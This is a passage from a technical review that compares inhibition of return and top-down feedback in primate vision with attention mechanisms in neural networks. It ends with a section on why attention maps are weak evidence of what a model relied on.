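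If the frontal eye field does send this record to the parietal cortex, it sends back information about the recent past as well as the current goal. V4 may show a related effect. *Priming of Attentional Selection in Macaque Visual Cortex* reports that V4 neurons took 11 milliseconds longer on average to distinguish a target from distractors when the target's position repeated from one trial to the next.

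### Does visual search keep a record?

In 1988 Klein proposed that inhibition of return makes search more efficient by marking rejected items. He showed people a probe after they had searched a display and found that they responded more slowly when it appeared at a place they had presumably checked. Other researchers had trouble replicating this at first, but later studies supported it. In one, *Inhibition of Return is a Foraging Facilitator in Visual Search*, people looked for Waldo in the "Where's Waldo?" books and then had to find a black disk. They took longer if the disk was near a place they had already looked at, but only if the picture was still visible. Wang and Klein reviewed such experiments in *Searching for inhibition of return in visual search* and concluded that the effect lasts at least a second, or about four inspected items.

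A record of rejected items should make search about twice as fast. If a person checks $n$ items one at a time with a perfect record, finding the target takes $(n+1)/2$ checks on average. With no record, each check has a $1/n$ chance of success, so the average is $n$. Increasing the number of items from 8 to 16 therefore adds 4 checks on average with a record and 8 without one.

Horowitz and Wolfe used this difference in 1998 to argue that visual search has no memory. People looked for a letter T among Ls, and in one condition all the letters jumped to random new positions about nine times a second, which made any record of checked places useless. If people normally relied on such a record, each added letter should have increased search time about twice as much as in a still display, but the increase was no larger than in the still display.

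Kristjánsson thought the target in Horowitz and Wolfe's experiment had too rarely landed in a place that people had already checked. In Kristjánsson's *In Search of Remembrance*, the items swapped places, so the target always moved to a position that a distractor had just occupied. Each added item lengthened the search by 37 milliseconds, compared with 11 in a still display. In a second experiment, the items could move to any of 64 positions. The target had a 6% chance of landing where a distractor had been when there were 4 items, and an 88% chance when there were 56. Moving the items made no significant difference to the time each item added in displays of up to 16 items, the range Horowitz and Wolfe had tested, but it increased that time in larger displays.

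Dickinson and Zelinsky (2013), in *New Evidence for Strategic Differences between Static and Dynamic Search Tasks*, report that Horowitz and Wolfe then tried Kristjánsson's method of using larger displays and slower changes, and again found no loss of efficiency.

A more basic objection is that people may search moving and still displays differently. When letters keep jumping, a person can watch one area and wait for the target to appear there. *Sit-and-Wait Strategies in Dynamic Visual Search* (von Mühlenen, Müller and Müller, 2003) tested this by letting participants see only a quarter of the moving display at a time. Participants searched as efficiently as with the whole display, and almost as accurately.

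Dickinson and Zelinsky found signs of the same strategy in eye movements. People moved their eyes less in the changing displays and stayed within a smaller area. With 17 letters, they missed 39% of the targets far from the center, compared with 8% in still displays. The study had only four participants, one of them an author, but the result fits the earlier work. If people use different strategies for the two kinds of display, equal search speeds don't show that search of a still display lacks memory.

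Eye movements in still displays also indicate that people keep a record, although an imperfect one, of what they have examined. *Visual search has memory* reports that people looked at some items again, but not in the pattern expected from a memoryless search. Many of the returns were to the target, as if people remembered which items they hadn't identified properly. Peterson, Beck and Vomela (2007) found that people use both memory of past items and planning of the route ahead to guide search, so inhibition of return isn't the only thing that can keep them from going back.

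People also return to places they have already looked at more often than the term "inhibition of return" suggests. Nikolaev and colleagues report that returns make up 10% to 40% of all fixations, depending on the task, and that they can make up for a first look that was too short. In *Temporal oculomotor inhibition of return and spatial facilitation of return*, Luke, Schmidt and Henderson (2013) found that people took longer to start an eye movement back to a place they had just left, but made such movements more often than chance would predict. A test therefore needs to measure both the delay before returning and the likelihood of returning, because a longer delay and a lower likelihood are separate effects.

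### Choosing a peak and suppressing it

Computer models of attention usually reduce inhibition of return to a simple rule. The best-known version is in the salience model that Itti, Koch and Niebur published in 1998. The model measures local contrast in color, brightness and orientation and combines the results into one salience map. It then repeats three steps:

1. Choose the location with the highest value.
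2. Suppress the values around that location.
3. Choose the highest value that remains.

Suppose locations A, B, C and D have salience values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, respectively. Without suppression, the model would choose A every time. If it permanently sets the value of each chosen location to zero, it visits A, B, C and D in that order.

In people the inhibition wears off. *Objects guide human gaze behavior in dynamic real-world scenes* describes a model in which it fades in a straight line. Ignoring its spread to nearby locations, the inhibition at location $j$ is

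$$I_j(t)=\max\big(0,\;1-r\,(t-t_j)\big)$$

where $t_j$ is the last time the model chose that location and $r$ is how fast the inhibition fades. If the salience is multiplied by $1-I_j$ and $r$ is 0.2 per step, the four locations compete as follows.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 | C |
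| 4 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 | A |

The model returns to A before it has examined D. With these numbers it never reaches D, because one of the other three has always recovered enough to win. A short-lived record prevents the model from getting stuck in one place but doesn't guarantee a complete search.

Satel and colleagues object that setting salience to zero for a few seconds is "clearly not how the primate brain accomplishes the task". The rule is still a useful tool, and Mehrani and Tsotsos applied it in their pop-out tests by masking each wrong peak and moving on to the next. In such cases the experimenter's program tracks which locations have been examined, so the result isn't evidence that the network itself has inhibition of return.

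### Repetition in models that write

Nothing in self-attention prevents a model from attending to the same token again. Given the same query and keys, softmax produces the same weights each time. A language model that stores the keys and values of earlier tokens doesn't store how much weight those tokens have received. It can still learn to shift its attention to other tokens, because the text it has written so far affects its next query.

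The lack of a record caused visible errors in early translation systems that used the attention method of Bahdanau and colleagues. They sometimes translated a word twice and left out another. In 2016 Tu and colleagues addressed this with "coverage", a running record of the attention each source word had received. See, Liu and Manning used a simple version in 2017 for a model that summarized news articles and tended to repeat itself. If $\alpha_{tj}$ is the weight on source word $j$ at output step $t$, the coverage and the penalty are

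$$C_{tj}=\sum_{t'<t}\alpha_{t'j}, \qquad L_t=\sum_j \min(\alpha_{tj},\,C_{tj})$$

Suppose the first step gives four source words weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If the second step uses the same weights, the penalty is 1, the highest possible. If it uses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 instead, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0, or 0.3.

See and colleagues applied the penalty during training and also gave the model the coverage values as an input whenever it computed new attention weights. When they supplied the coverage values without the penalty, the model didn't learn to repeat itself less. A system can therefore have a record of what it has attended to and fail to use it.

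Coverage closely resembles inhibition of return because it records where attention went and discourages the model from attending there again. But coverage doesn't fade as inhibition of return does, and a high attention weight counts as coverage even if the model made little use of the word. The model also needs to attend to some words more than once, for instance when one source word needs three words in the translation. Tu and colleagues allowed for this by estimating how many output words each source word would need.

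Some attention heads in language models reduce repetition in a very different way. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one such head in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers the probability that it comes next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head makes a second "love" less likely and therefore "war" more likely.

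This head makes the model less likely to repeat an earlier word, but it has no record of what the model has examined. It works by giving the earlier word a high attention weight, so a model that stops repeating itself may still be attending to the same tokens.

### Models that view an image in steps

Models that process one part of an image after another are more directly comparable to visual search. Dallain and colleagues used the select-and-suppress rule to choose which regions to show their classifier. They took the highest point on DINO's attention map, revealed a square of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 patches around it, and set that part of the map to a negative number. They did this ten times per image.

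The procedure keeps a record of the places it has chosen, but that record is in the code around the transformer. DINO also processes the whole image before the first choice, and the map doesn't change in response to the classifier's output. A person who finds a leash in one part of a scene might look for a dog next, whereas this procedure would continue down the same list of places.

*CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with its own memory. The model receives a series of small crops, or glimpses, of a scene and stores what it learns in a "canvas", a grid of tokens that each stand for a fixed part of the scene. It reads from the canvas while processing a new glimpse and then updates it, so earlier glimpses can affect how it interprets the new one. On a test that required labeling every pixel in a scene, its score rose from 38.5% after one glimpse to 45.9% after several.

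CanViT stores information about the locations it has examined but has no tendency to avoid them. Berreby and colleagues deliberately separated memory from the choice of where to look, and trained the model on a billion random glimpses. They argue that, with perfect vision and memory, a viewer that looks around at random would eventually do as well as one that looks strategically, provided the scene doesn't change. If so, avoiding old locations mainly saves time.

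*Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* (Salehi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows that a recurrent network that moves from digit to digit can also learn to avoid returning to digits it has already examined.

Vision-language models that crop images have another kind of record, since their earlier requests usually remain in the text they read. Horowitz and Wolfe had to shuffle the display because they couldn't delete a person's memory, but an experimenter could test whether a model uses its record by deleting the earlier requests and crops partway through a search. If the model then returned more often to regions it had already examined, the record had been helping it avoid them.

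A model can have a low rate of returns without keeping any record of where it has looked, for example by always cropping from left to right. People's eyes also tend to continue in the same direction from one movement to the next. The experimenter would therefore need to start the search at different places and compare the model with one that only follows a fixed direction. Some returns should count in the model's favor, such as a second, closer crop of a label that was too blurred to read the first time.

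## Adding top-down feedback to a model

A model can be made to process images according to a goal in several ways, not all of which need a feedback loop. The goal signal can enter at different points, it can multiply the model's activations or add to them, and the process can run for one round or many. The model can learn to use the signal from labels, outlines of objects or rewards.

### Goal-driven gain without a loop

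A purely feedforward network can have something like feature-based attention. Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design*, started with a convolutional network that recognizes 1,000 kinds of object and kept its weights fixed. They then multiplied each of the 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer by a separate gain:

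$$\hat z_{ijk}=a_k\,z_{ijk}$$

Here $z_{ijk}$ is the response of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $a_k$ is the gain for that feature across the whole image. A separate set of gains was trained for each of 2,000 pairs of object classes and compared with general-purpose gains trained on all 1,000 classes.

The specialized gains improved accuracy for every pair, with the largest improvements for the hardest pairs. Pairs with an error rate 10 percentage points higher under the general gains tended to improve by nearly 7 points more. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that general gains are a compromise, because a feature that separates two similar classes may cause confusion among others.

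Some of the improvement may have come from the network simply giving certain answers more often. Half of the training images for each specialized set came from its two classes, and the test used only images of those classes. Favoring those two answers would therefore have raised the score, since the test had no images of other classes on which this habit would have caused errors.

This design suits a system with a few goals that the developer knows in advance. Its gains depend only on the task, so they can't change in response to what the network detects in an image. A loop is useful when the model's next search target depends on what it has already detected.

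### Feeding a memory back into self-attention

Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025), in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, built such a loop and tested it on a task that neuroscientists give to monkeys. Each trial shows one small gray image at each of seven time steps, numbered 0 to 6. A cue appears in one of two corners at step 1, followed by a blank image. Four striped patches appear at step 3, one in each quarter of the image. On half of the trials, one patch turns at step 5. The model must report the change, or wait until the end if there is none.

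The cue's appearance also indicates how reliable it is. If a change occurs, the probability that it will be at the cued location is 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. There are four locations, so a 25% cue provides no information about where to look.

The model receives only the current image, so it has to remember the cue. Its memory is an LSTM with a separate state for each quarter of the image. At every step, the memory helps to determine the queries, keys and values:

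$$Q=(XW_{XQ})\odot(HW_{HQ}),\quad K=(XW_{XK})\odot(HW_{HK}),\quad V=(XW_{XV})\odot(HW_{HV})$$

$$Z=X+\text{softmax}(QK^T)\,V$$

$X$ holds the features of the four image patches, $H$ is the memory from the previous step, the $W$ matrices are learned, and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. The result $Z$ updates the memory. One small network then uses the memory to select an action, either waiting or reporting a change, and another estimates the coming reward. The memory for each patch updates separately, so information can pass between patches only through self-attention.

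Morgan and colleagues trained the model with a reward of 1 for correctly reporting a change or for waiting until the end of a trial that had no change. The training cues varied in reliability, and some were 100% reliable. After training, the model detected a 10-degree change at the location of a 100% cue on about 50% of trials. When the researchers moved the change to an uncued location, the model detected it on only about 15% of trials. In training, a 100% cue had never been wrong, so monitoring the other locations could not have increased the model's reward. With a 25% cue, the difference in detection mostly disappeared.

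During a trial, nearly all the attention weight went to the cue's location when the cue appeared and stayed there during the blank image. The weights evened out when the striped patches appeared, then shifted back towards the cued location just before the change. Morgan and colleagues point out a similar pattern in monkeys, where attention often has little effect on a neuron's first response to a stimulus and a larger effect when the animal expects an important event. The model's task was easier, though, because the change always came at step 5 and the model's input included the current step number.

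Salience also competed with the goal. A large change at an uncued location drew attention weight away from the cued location, but it drew less away when the cue was reliable.

Morgan and colleagues then changed the attention weights directly, much as an experimenter might stimulate the frontal eye field or superior colliculus. Forcing attention to one location at the moment of the change affected how often and how quickly the model reported changes. Increasing attention to the cued location when the cue appeared had almost no effect, a result they compare with those of stimulating the colliculus in monkeys. But the weight there was already close to 1, so it could not have increased much.

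They also trained four alternative versions.

| How the memory enters | Training signal | Effect of the cue on detection | Attention over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies queries, keys and values | Reward | Strong | Shifts to the cued location before the change |
| Adds to queries, keys and values | Reward | Moderate | Shifts weakly |
| Joins the image patches as extra tokens | Reward | Weak | No clear pattern |
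| Multiplies | Label for each trial (change or no change) | None | Weak, no clear pattern |
| Multiplies | Correct action at each step | None | Weak, no clear pattern |

Morgan and colleagues describe these differences in words rather than numbers, so the table is a rough guide. It also ranks the versions by how closely they resemble monkeys. The two versions without a cueing effect still performed the task reasonably well and detected large changes wherever they occurred, which might be preferable in a security camera, for example.

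### Gating features at every level

The network of Salehi and colleagues, which learned to move from one digit to the next, applies feedback to image features instead of attention weights. It is a convolutional network with two pathways. The feature pathway runs upward through several levels to a narrow stage at the top, and the attention pathway runs back down. At each level, the attention pathway combines the signal from above with the features at that level to produce a map $a$, whose values lie between −1 and 1. In the next round, the network multiplies the features by a gain based on this map:

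$$\hat X_t^{\ell}=X_t^{\ell}\odot\big(1+0.5\,a_{t-1}^{\ell}\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the level and $t$ is the round. The gain at any level therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.5. This feedback is modulatory, and it can't silence a feature in one step. However, its effects can accumulate. If one object received a gain of 1.5 at each of five levels and another received 0.5, their responses would differ by a factor of 243, although normalization between levels would reduce this.

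The first round uses a uniform map, which affects every feature equally. The attention pathway receives the goal as either a task number or a prompt specifying what to find. Recurrent layers at the top provide memory.

Salehi and colleagues trained a single network on seven tasks with handwritten digits. Some tasks provided the digit's correct label, some a mask (a map of the target's pixels), and some both.

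| Task | Training signal | Rounds | Digits classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a digit partly hidden by moving clutter | Label | 3 | 99% |
| Select the digit at a cued location | Both | 5 | 99% |
| Follow an arrow to one of eight digits | Label | 3 | 99% |
| Find the odd one out among nine digits | Label | 2 | 99% |
| Find the digit named in a prompt | Mask | 2 | 89% |
| Track a moving digit among others | Both | 7 | 99% |
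| Visit up to three digits in turn | Both | 2 per digit | 95% |

The 89% for the search task means little because the prompt already specifies the digit. The network scored 83% on a better measure, attention accuracy, which is the share of pixels it correctly marks as target or background, adjusted so that chance is 50%.

The network reached 95% on visiting digits in turn because it was trained specifically to do so. After every second round, the training procedure compared the network's map with the masks of the digits it had not yet visited and treated the closest match as the correct answer. The network could visit the digits in any order, but returning to an earlier one counted as an error. Feedback and memory made the behavior possible, but Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that inhibition of return didn't arise from them spontaneously.

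A larger version learned three tasks with photographs of animals. It correctly classified 87% of animals placed in front of moving backgrounds and 84% of animals that a cue had marked. Its attention accuracy was 96% and 91% on these two tasks, and 92% on the third, which was to find the animal named in a prompt. So the method works on more than digits. But many of the scenes were composites of separate photographs, and the edges of a pasted animal may be easier to find than those of an animal in its natural surroundings.

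### Choosing where feedback enters

Feedback to the features is the option closest to cortical gain, and it can preserve details that later layers would otherwise lose. The best level to target depends on the goal. In *Flexible Context-Driven Sensory Processing in Dynamical Vision Models*, Govindarajan, Iyer and colleagues trained a recurrent network to see a cue, such as a color or shape, and count the matching objects in a scene. A higher stage multiplied the features in four lower areas. When the researchers switched off this feedback one area at a time, losing it in the early areas did the most harm to counting by color, while losing it in the late areas did the most harm to counting by shape. A designer who doesn't know which features the goals will involve should therefore let feedback reach several levels.

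The attention scores are a convenient place to add feedback to an already trained transformer. *FeedbackTrack* (Cang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback to transformers that follow an object through a video. It divides the layers into groups of four and returns each group's output for one frame to the first layer of the same group for the next frame. There, the feedback adds a small amount to the queries of the tokens in the search area and multiplies the output of self-attention by factors close to 1. Both effects start out tiny, so training begins with a model that works almost exactly as before.

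They tested this on five versions of two trackers. Scores rose by 2.3 to 4.1 points on a benchmark that measures the average overlap between the object's predicted and true positions. The smallest version of one tracker improved from 76.5 to 80.6. On another benchmark, the gains were 1.1 to 1.8 points. Feedback to the queries alone provided most of the improvement.

Feedback can also act on the values. *FOCUS* (Santhosh and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) does this, without further training, in a vision-language model that describes a video in short bursts of frames. After each burst, it measures which parts of the image the model attended to while writing its response, and combines this with a map of where the image has changed. During the next response, it multiplies the stored values of image tokens in the highlighted regions by up to 1.05, and those of other tokens by as little as 0.96. It repeats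 this for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes, so after 100 tokens a value could have grown 131-fold or shrunk to less than 2% of its original size.

The method changes how much each image token contributes to the text, but not how the model encoded the image. It didn't clearly improve accuracy. On 500 multiple-choice questions about videos, the model scored 74.8% with feedback and 73.6% without it, a difference of six questions that Santhosh and Jhunjhunwala treat as noise. Their system uses fewer than half as many model calls as one that processes frames on a fixed schedule, with about the same accuracy, because it runs the model on fewer, more widely spaced bursts. The feedback doesn't affect the number of bursts.

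Giving the model its memory as extra tokens requires the least engineering, because a transformer can already use any token in its input. This option performed worst of the three in Morgan and colleagues' small model, but that is weak evidence against using it in large models, which have much more training in using information from other tokens.

### Multiplying or adding

In the additive version of Morgan and colleagues' model, the score that one patch gives another has four parts:

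$$(q_X+q_H)\cdot(k_X+k_H)=q_X\cdot k_X+q_X\cdot k_H+q_H\cdot k_X+q_H\cdot k_H$$

where the subscript $X$ marks the contribution of the image and $H$ that of the memory. The last part doesn't involve the image at all, so the memory can direct attention whatever the image contains. In the multiplicative version, the score is

$$\sum_d \big(q_{X,d}\,k_{X,d}\big)\big(q_{H,d}\,k_{H,d}\big)$$

Here the memory scales each feature's contribution to the match. Suppose color contributes 2 to the score and orientation contributes 1. If the memory multiplies color by 0 and orientation by 3, the score is 3 and depends only on orientation. An additive signal could cancel color's contribution only if it happened to equal −2, and the value needed can change with each image. Multiplication therefore suits tasks where the goal determines which features should count.

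It is less suitable when the feedback has to supply evidence that the image lacks. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* describes networks with four visual and three auditory areas. One task was to classify images accompanied by sounds. Sometimes the image was ambiguous and the sound resolved it, and sometimes the image was clear and the sound was misleading. In the "brainlike" version, visual areas drove auditory areas and received feedback from them. A "reversed" version swapped these roles.

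When feedback could only multiply, the brainlike version was slow to learn to use the sounds and ended up less accurate on ambiguous images than the reversed version. Its accuracy rose sharply when feedback could also weakly drive the visual areas. A likely reason is that a multiplier can strengthen the evidence in an ambiguous image but can't add the missing information. An additive signal, like driving feedback in the cortex, can produce activity for an absent object, so a designer who uses one should test the model on images that don't contain the expected object.

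Feedback of either kind needs a limit because each round builds on the last. Salehi and colleagues restrict the gain to a fixed range, and Cang and colleagues keep what they add to the queries small relative to the queries.

### Choosing the number of rounds and the training signal

Two or three rounds were enough for most of the tasks that Salehi and colleagues tested. Tasks in which selection has to spread step by step, such as the curve tracing done by Mollard and colleagues' network, need more. A model can sometimes keep working for more rounds than it was trained on, as the digit-tracking network did when following its target.

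Labels are the easiest training signal to collect, but they don't specify where the model should attend. Salehi and colleagues' network nevertheless learned accurate attention maps for several tasks from labels alone. In the arrow task, for example, it attended first to the arrow and then to the digit. It probably benefited from being trained with masks on other tasks, so this result doesn't show that labels would be enough for a model trained on one task.

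Masks are the better choice if the map itself matters, for instance if a person will inspect it. But someone has to draw them, and they push the model towards marking whole objects even when a small part would be enough for the answer. Rewards suit tasks that unfold over time, because the designer has to judge only the final decision. Among Morgan and colleagues' versions, only those trained with rewards relied more on the more reliable cues. One small task is not enough to establish that rewards generally have this effect.

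### Making a fair comparison

A model with feedback usually does more computation than the model it replaces, and extra computation can improve accuracy whether or not the feedback carries information about a goal. One example is a five-layer network that runs for three rounds, with its top layer sending feedback to the bottom one. The table leaves out the feedback connections.

| Network | Sets of layer weights | Layers computed | Effective depth |
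|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, one pass | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Five layers, three rounds, top-down feedback | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Fifteen different layers, one pass | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Five layers run three times in a row, no top-down gain | 5 | 15 | 15 |

Effective depth is the largest number of layers that information can pass through before the output. The five-layer network in the first row has the same number of parameters as the feedback model but a third of its computation and depth. The fifteen-layer network matches the feedback model's computation and depth but has three times as many parameters. The last network, a recurrent-depth model, matches all three, so it is the best test of whether top-down gain adds anything beyond repeating the layers. The fifteen-layer network is still a useful comparison because a developer with enough memory would probably build it instead of the feedback model.

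To control for the number of parameters, Cang and colleagues kept the feedback modules but gave them the group's input from the current frame instead of its output from the previous frame. This version scored only 0.3 to 0.9 points higher than the original tracker, and the version with real feedback scored 1.8 to 3.2 points higher than that, so the additional parameters explain little of the gain. Cang and colleagues attribute the rest to information from the past. However, the previous frame's output has also passed through four more layers than the current frame's input, so the benefit could come partly from greater effective depth. Running the current frame twice and feeding back its own output would separate the two explanations.

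Govindarajan and colleagues' full network counted correctly on 99% of color trials, 95% of shape trials and 73% of trials that combined the two. When they trained it without feedback, accuracy fell to 38%, compared with about 17% for guessing. This shows that their design depends on feedback, though a different design might do the task without it. Switching feedback off after training, by contrast, shows only that the trained network has come to rely on it.

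For a similar reason, comparing the early and late rounds of one model can exaggerate the benefit of feedback. Salehi and colleagues trained a two-round network to classify the sex of people in photographs, using a dataset in which most of the blond people are women. The first round relied heavily on hair color, while the second relied more on the face and was more accurate. But they scored only the second answer during training, so a feedforward network trained to answer after one pass might have done better than this network's first round.

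The models also need to receive the same information in the same order. Govindarajan and colleagues compared their network with several standard feedforward models, including two vision transformers, but those models received the cue and scene together because they couldn't process a sequence. They didn't have to store the cue, but they also couldn't use it to adjust their processing before the scene appeared. A transformer that received the cue and scene as successive frames would be a closer match.

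Another control is to send the model the wrong feedback, such as the memory from another trial or, as in Ruthardt and colleagues' test, the wrong object name. If accuracy stays high, the model benefits from the extra processing but not from the content of the feedback.

### Resemblance to primates and better performance

Salehi and colleagues say they aimed to study attention in the brain, not to improve on existing AI models. Their network reproduces some human weaknesses as well as strengths. In a test with two striped patches, it detected an 8.8-degree rotation half the time after a neutral cue. A correct cue lowered this threshold to 8.2 degrees, but a misleading cue raised it to 10.1. Psychologists would recognize the last result as a form of inattentional blindness, in which people miss something visible because their attention is elsewhere. This weakness makes the network a better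 model of human vision, though it also makes it worse at detecting unexpected events.

The audiovisual study gives the clearest evidence that a model can resemble people more closely without being more accurate. It compared the brainlike network with a control that had the same connections, but with all those between areas made driving, so that none carried top-down feedback. The control was about as accurate as the brainlike network with both multiplying and driving feedback. When the image and sound were ambiguous and pointed to different answers, the brainlike network consistently favored the image, as people tend to do, while the control's preference varied with the task and between training runs.

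Feedback can therefore change how a model resolves a conflict without making it more accurate overall. Whether this helps depends on the data. When the researchers trained the networks on visual and auditory tasks together, the brainlike network was the fastest to learn to ignore misleading sounds but slower than the others to learn to ignore misleading images. The sounds were easier to learn than the images, so some networks relied on them too much, and a preference for images protected against this. With easy images and difficult sounds, the same preference could be a handicap.

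Designers who want to model the brain should test whether their model makes the same errors and has the same preferences as people or monkeys, while those who want a better product should test whether it outperforms a control model that uses the same amount of computation. Among the systems described here, FeedbackTrack has the best evidence of a practical gain, although it resembles the brain only loosely.

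### The cost, and why large models have done without feedback

A computer can process all the patches of an image at once, but it has to run rounds of feedback one after another, because each new round needs the signal from the previous one. Three full rounds therefore take about three times as long as one, however many processors the computer has.

Training also takes more memory. To work out how each weight should change, the standard method keeps the intermediate results of every layer. In a network with feedback, this method is called backpropagation through time, and it has to keep those results for every round. If one pass needs 10 gigabytes for them, six rounds need about 60. Discarding some results and computing them again later saves memory but takes more time.

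Cang and colleagues avoid this by treating the previous frame's output as fixed during training. The model learns to use that output, but it doesn't learn to make its output more useful for the next frame. The feedback added less than 1% to the number of parameters and slowed the trackers by only 0.2% to 7.4%.

Top-down feedback would slow training much more for a language model, which is probably the main reason developers haven't used it. An ordinary transformer handles all the tokens of a text together during training, so a 30-layer model can process 4,000 tokens in 30 successive steps. If the first layer at each token depended on the last layer's state at the previous token, the model would need 120,000 successive steps, and most of the parallel hardware that makes large-scale training practical would be idle.

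Feedback would also make it harder for a model to reuse earlier computation. A vision-language model can encode a photograph once and then answer ten questions about it. If each question changed the encoding, the model would have to process the photograph ten times. If each new word changed the image tokens, their stored keys and values would be out of date after every word.

Developers also have alternatives that fit their existing training methods. They can add layers, train on more data, let the model write out its reasoning or give it a tool for enlarging part of an image. To be worth adding, feedback has to outperform these with the same amount of compute, and none of the studies described here made that comparison in a large general-purpose model.

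The case for feedback is strongest in video and robotics. Frames arrive in sequence anyway, so the model can use the result from one frame to guide the next without processing any frame twice. However, the feedback always arrives one frame late. It can help a model track a cyclist through traffic, but if the cyclist appears in only one frame, the model can't use the feedback to reprocess that frame.

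## Using attention weights as evidence of what a model relied on

An attention map displays attention weights as bright and dark areas over an image, or as highlighting over a text. Each weight is only one token's share in one average, which one head computes in one layer, and the model may have made little use of that average. People tend to read the map as they would read a person's attention, because the operation has the same name. If a model labels a photograph "dog" and the brightest area of its map is a leash, they tend to conclude that the leash influenced the answer, as they naturally would if a person had attended to the leash.

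Checking such a reading takes four steps:

1. Look at the weights, and note which layer, head and receiving token they belong to.
2. Multiply each weight by the size of the value it applies to.
3. Follow the information through the layers, back to where the token's content came from and forward to the output.
4. Intervene by removing or replacing the suspected information, and see whether the output changes.

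The first three steps produce a hypothesis about what the model relied on, and the fourth tests it. Results from monkeys show why the test is needed. Inactivating the superior colliculus impaired the monkeys' attention even though the usual sign of attention in visual area MT stayed normal.

### Accounting for the size of the values

Suppose token A has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while token B has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. A contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the average, and B contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. B's contribution is more than five times as large as A's, even though A is nine times brighter on the attention map.

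Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring attention in this way. They wrote a head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value after the head's output matrix. The length of $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ is then the size of token $j$'s contribution.

They applied this to BERT, an early transformer language model with 144 heads, as it processed passages from Wikipedia. Commas, periods and the special markers in each text received large weights but contributed little. For the marker that separates two paragraphs, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the marker's vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, a difference that a map of the weights alone would miss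 because the weights had almost no relation to how common the words were.

The length of a token's contribution can mislead too. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contribution has a length of 3, but they sum to zero. A long contribution can also point in a direction that no later layer uses.

### Tokens that collect weight but carry little content

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), language models put this surplus weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.95 and a value vector of length 0.02, while the other tokens share the remaining 0.05 and have value vectors of length 1. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.07, so the head contributes almost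 nothing, even though a map of its weights would show intense attention to the first token.

Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A constant in the softmax denominator, like the one in normalization models of the cortex, would allow all the weights to be small, so the head wouldn't need a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) lists several newer designs that reduce sinks by changing softmax or gating the values.

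Leaving the first token out of an attention map doesn't remove every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens far into a text that behave normally in early layers and become sinks in the middle ones. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks arise through different mechanisms in different architectures, so a correction that works for one model may fail for another.

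*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced a related problem in vision transformers to a small share of the image patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of the patch tokens had norms roughly ten times as large as the others. These tokens usually came from uniform areas such as a plain background, yet their attention weights from the class token were high.

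To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers were worse at identifying a patch's position from a long token than from an ordinary one (23% accuracy against 42%), but better at identifying what the whole image showed. For aircraft models, accuracy was 79% with a long token and 17% with an ordinary one, though the gap was only 3 points on ImageNet. The model apparently discards the details of an uninformative patch and uses its token to store information about the whole image. A bright spot on a patch of sky in an attention map therefore doesn't mean that the model relied on the sky.

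Their remedy was to add a few tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. Models trained with registers no longer produced the long patch tokens, and their attention maps were much cleaner. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that registers clean up DINOv2's maps. They also found long tokens in smaller models, and some patches that had unusually high weights even though their tokens weren't unusually long. Filtering out the long tokens would therefore leave some misleading bright spots on the map.

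Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of an image model seemed to produce the long tokens. Moving these neurons' activity to an extra blank token gave cleaner maps without retraining the model, but setting the activity to zero lowered accuracy by about 20%. The model therefore uses the information in the long tokens, even though the bright spots they create in the maps are a misleading guide to location.

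A cleaner attention map isn't necessarily a more faithful one. Jiang and colleagues scored the maps by how well they outlined the main object, and one model's score rose from 34.7 to 40.0. The score measures agreement with what a person would consider important, which may differ from what the model used. A map that leaves out the register also omits any weight the class token gives it.

### The dispute of 2019

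The best-known argument about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions concerned recurrent networks rather than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied LSTMs that used Bahdanau-style attention to classify texts and answer questions. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

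Jain and Wallace first ranked the words in each text by attention weight and by how sensitive the output was to each word. On film reviews, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.37 in an LSTM, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before combining them. They suspected that the LSTM's internal states caused the difference, because the state at each word can also contain information about the surrounding words. A high weight on "waste" may therefore reflect the rest of the sentence. The same problem arises in a transformer after the first layer, because each token's representation already contains information from other tokens.

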